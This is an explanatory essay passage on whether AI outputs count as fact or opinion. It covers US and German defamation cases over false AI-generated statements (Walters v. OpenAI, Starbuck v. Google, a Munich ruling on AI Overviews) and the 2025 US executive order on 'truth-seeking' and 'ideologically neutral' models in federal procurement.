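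Lasting disagreement wouldn't refute realism, because learners can disagree forever about a question that has a true answer, as they do in the example about exercise and sleep. Models can also agree on a moral issue without agreeing about values. Two models might both come to oppose the death penalty because they had learned that it doesn't deter crime, even though one cares most about preventing crime and the other about mercy.

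### What the courts ask

Calling a statement an opinion does not by itself protect it under American libel law. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper column implied that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Supreme Court reasoned that "in my opinion he is a liar" can imply a factual claim just as "he is a liar" does, and it considered whether the statement could be proved false. Under that test, a diagnosis can be a factual claim, unlike a pure judgement of taste.

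A libel claim also fails if no reasonable reader would take the statement as fact. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over an obscene parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine because it was obviously a joke.

What the reader knew was central to *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, the journalist knew that ChatGPT invents things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and realized within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". It also found no evidence of negligence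 or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had also suggested a broader defence, that "probabilistic" outputs can never really count as fact. But whether a statement can be proved false doesn't depend on how a program chose the words, and court records could show whether anyone had accused Walters. The court instead based its decision on what this reader knew. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if warnings were always enough to prevent liability, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

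In July 2026, a Delaware court was less receptive to the same arguments. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, and Google does not claim that the statements were true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that the judge let the case proceed and postponed deciding the effect of any warnings. She noted that Delaware law does not require anyone to have believed the statements.

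Starbuck's evidence includes an output from Google's AI that gives 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe this output while calling the others false. The judge replied that the number might be right and that she could not assume the AI's outputs were always false. At this stage she had to decide only whether Starbuck's allegations were conceivable, so the ruling doesn't establish that the number is correct.

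The Munich Regional Court ruled in May 2026 on AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. One had stated that a publisher was known for dubious business practices, apparently because the AI had confused it with other companies. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

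German courts distinguish fact from opinion much as Milkovich does. In another case, which did not involve AI, LG München I's *Abgrenzung von Meinungsäußerung und Tatsachenbehauptung* (2026) classed a statement as a factual claim because evidence could show whether it was true. But according to the summary of the Google judgment, Google is also liable for unlawful opinions about businesses, so calling an output an opinion would not always protect the company.

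### The US order on "truth-seeking" models

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), that sets two requirements for the language models US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

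The two requirements roughly match the two meanings of opinion, but many questions don't fit neatly under either. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among concepts it associates with DEI. An experiment can show whether employers respond differently to identical applications under different names. Whether the result is unjust, and what anyone should do about it, depends partly on values. A model could violate the truth-seeking rule by leaving out the experimental result, or the neutrality rule by presenting one view of justice as established.

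The ban on building in judgements also applies only to what developers do intentionally. A political lean that a model picks up from an unbalanced training set may be just as strong, even if no developer intended it.

In practice, the order has so far mainly required disclosure. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that the guidance requires vendors to disclose how they build, train and modify their models, but doesn't prohibit any particular model. The guidance exempts national security systems and free open-source models, among others. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing rules.

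The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October 2026, calling compliance mandatory and supplying model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The official and the contractor can check the records if the complaint is about a false date, but if the complaint is that an answer favoured an ideology, they may first have to agree on what a neutral answer would have been.
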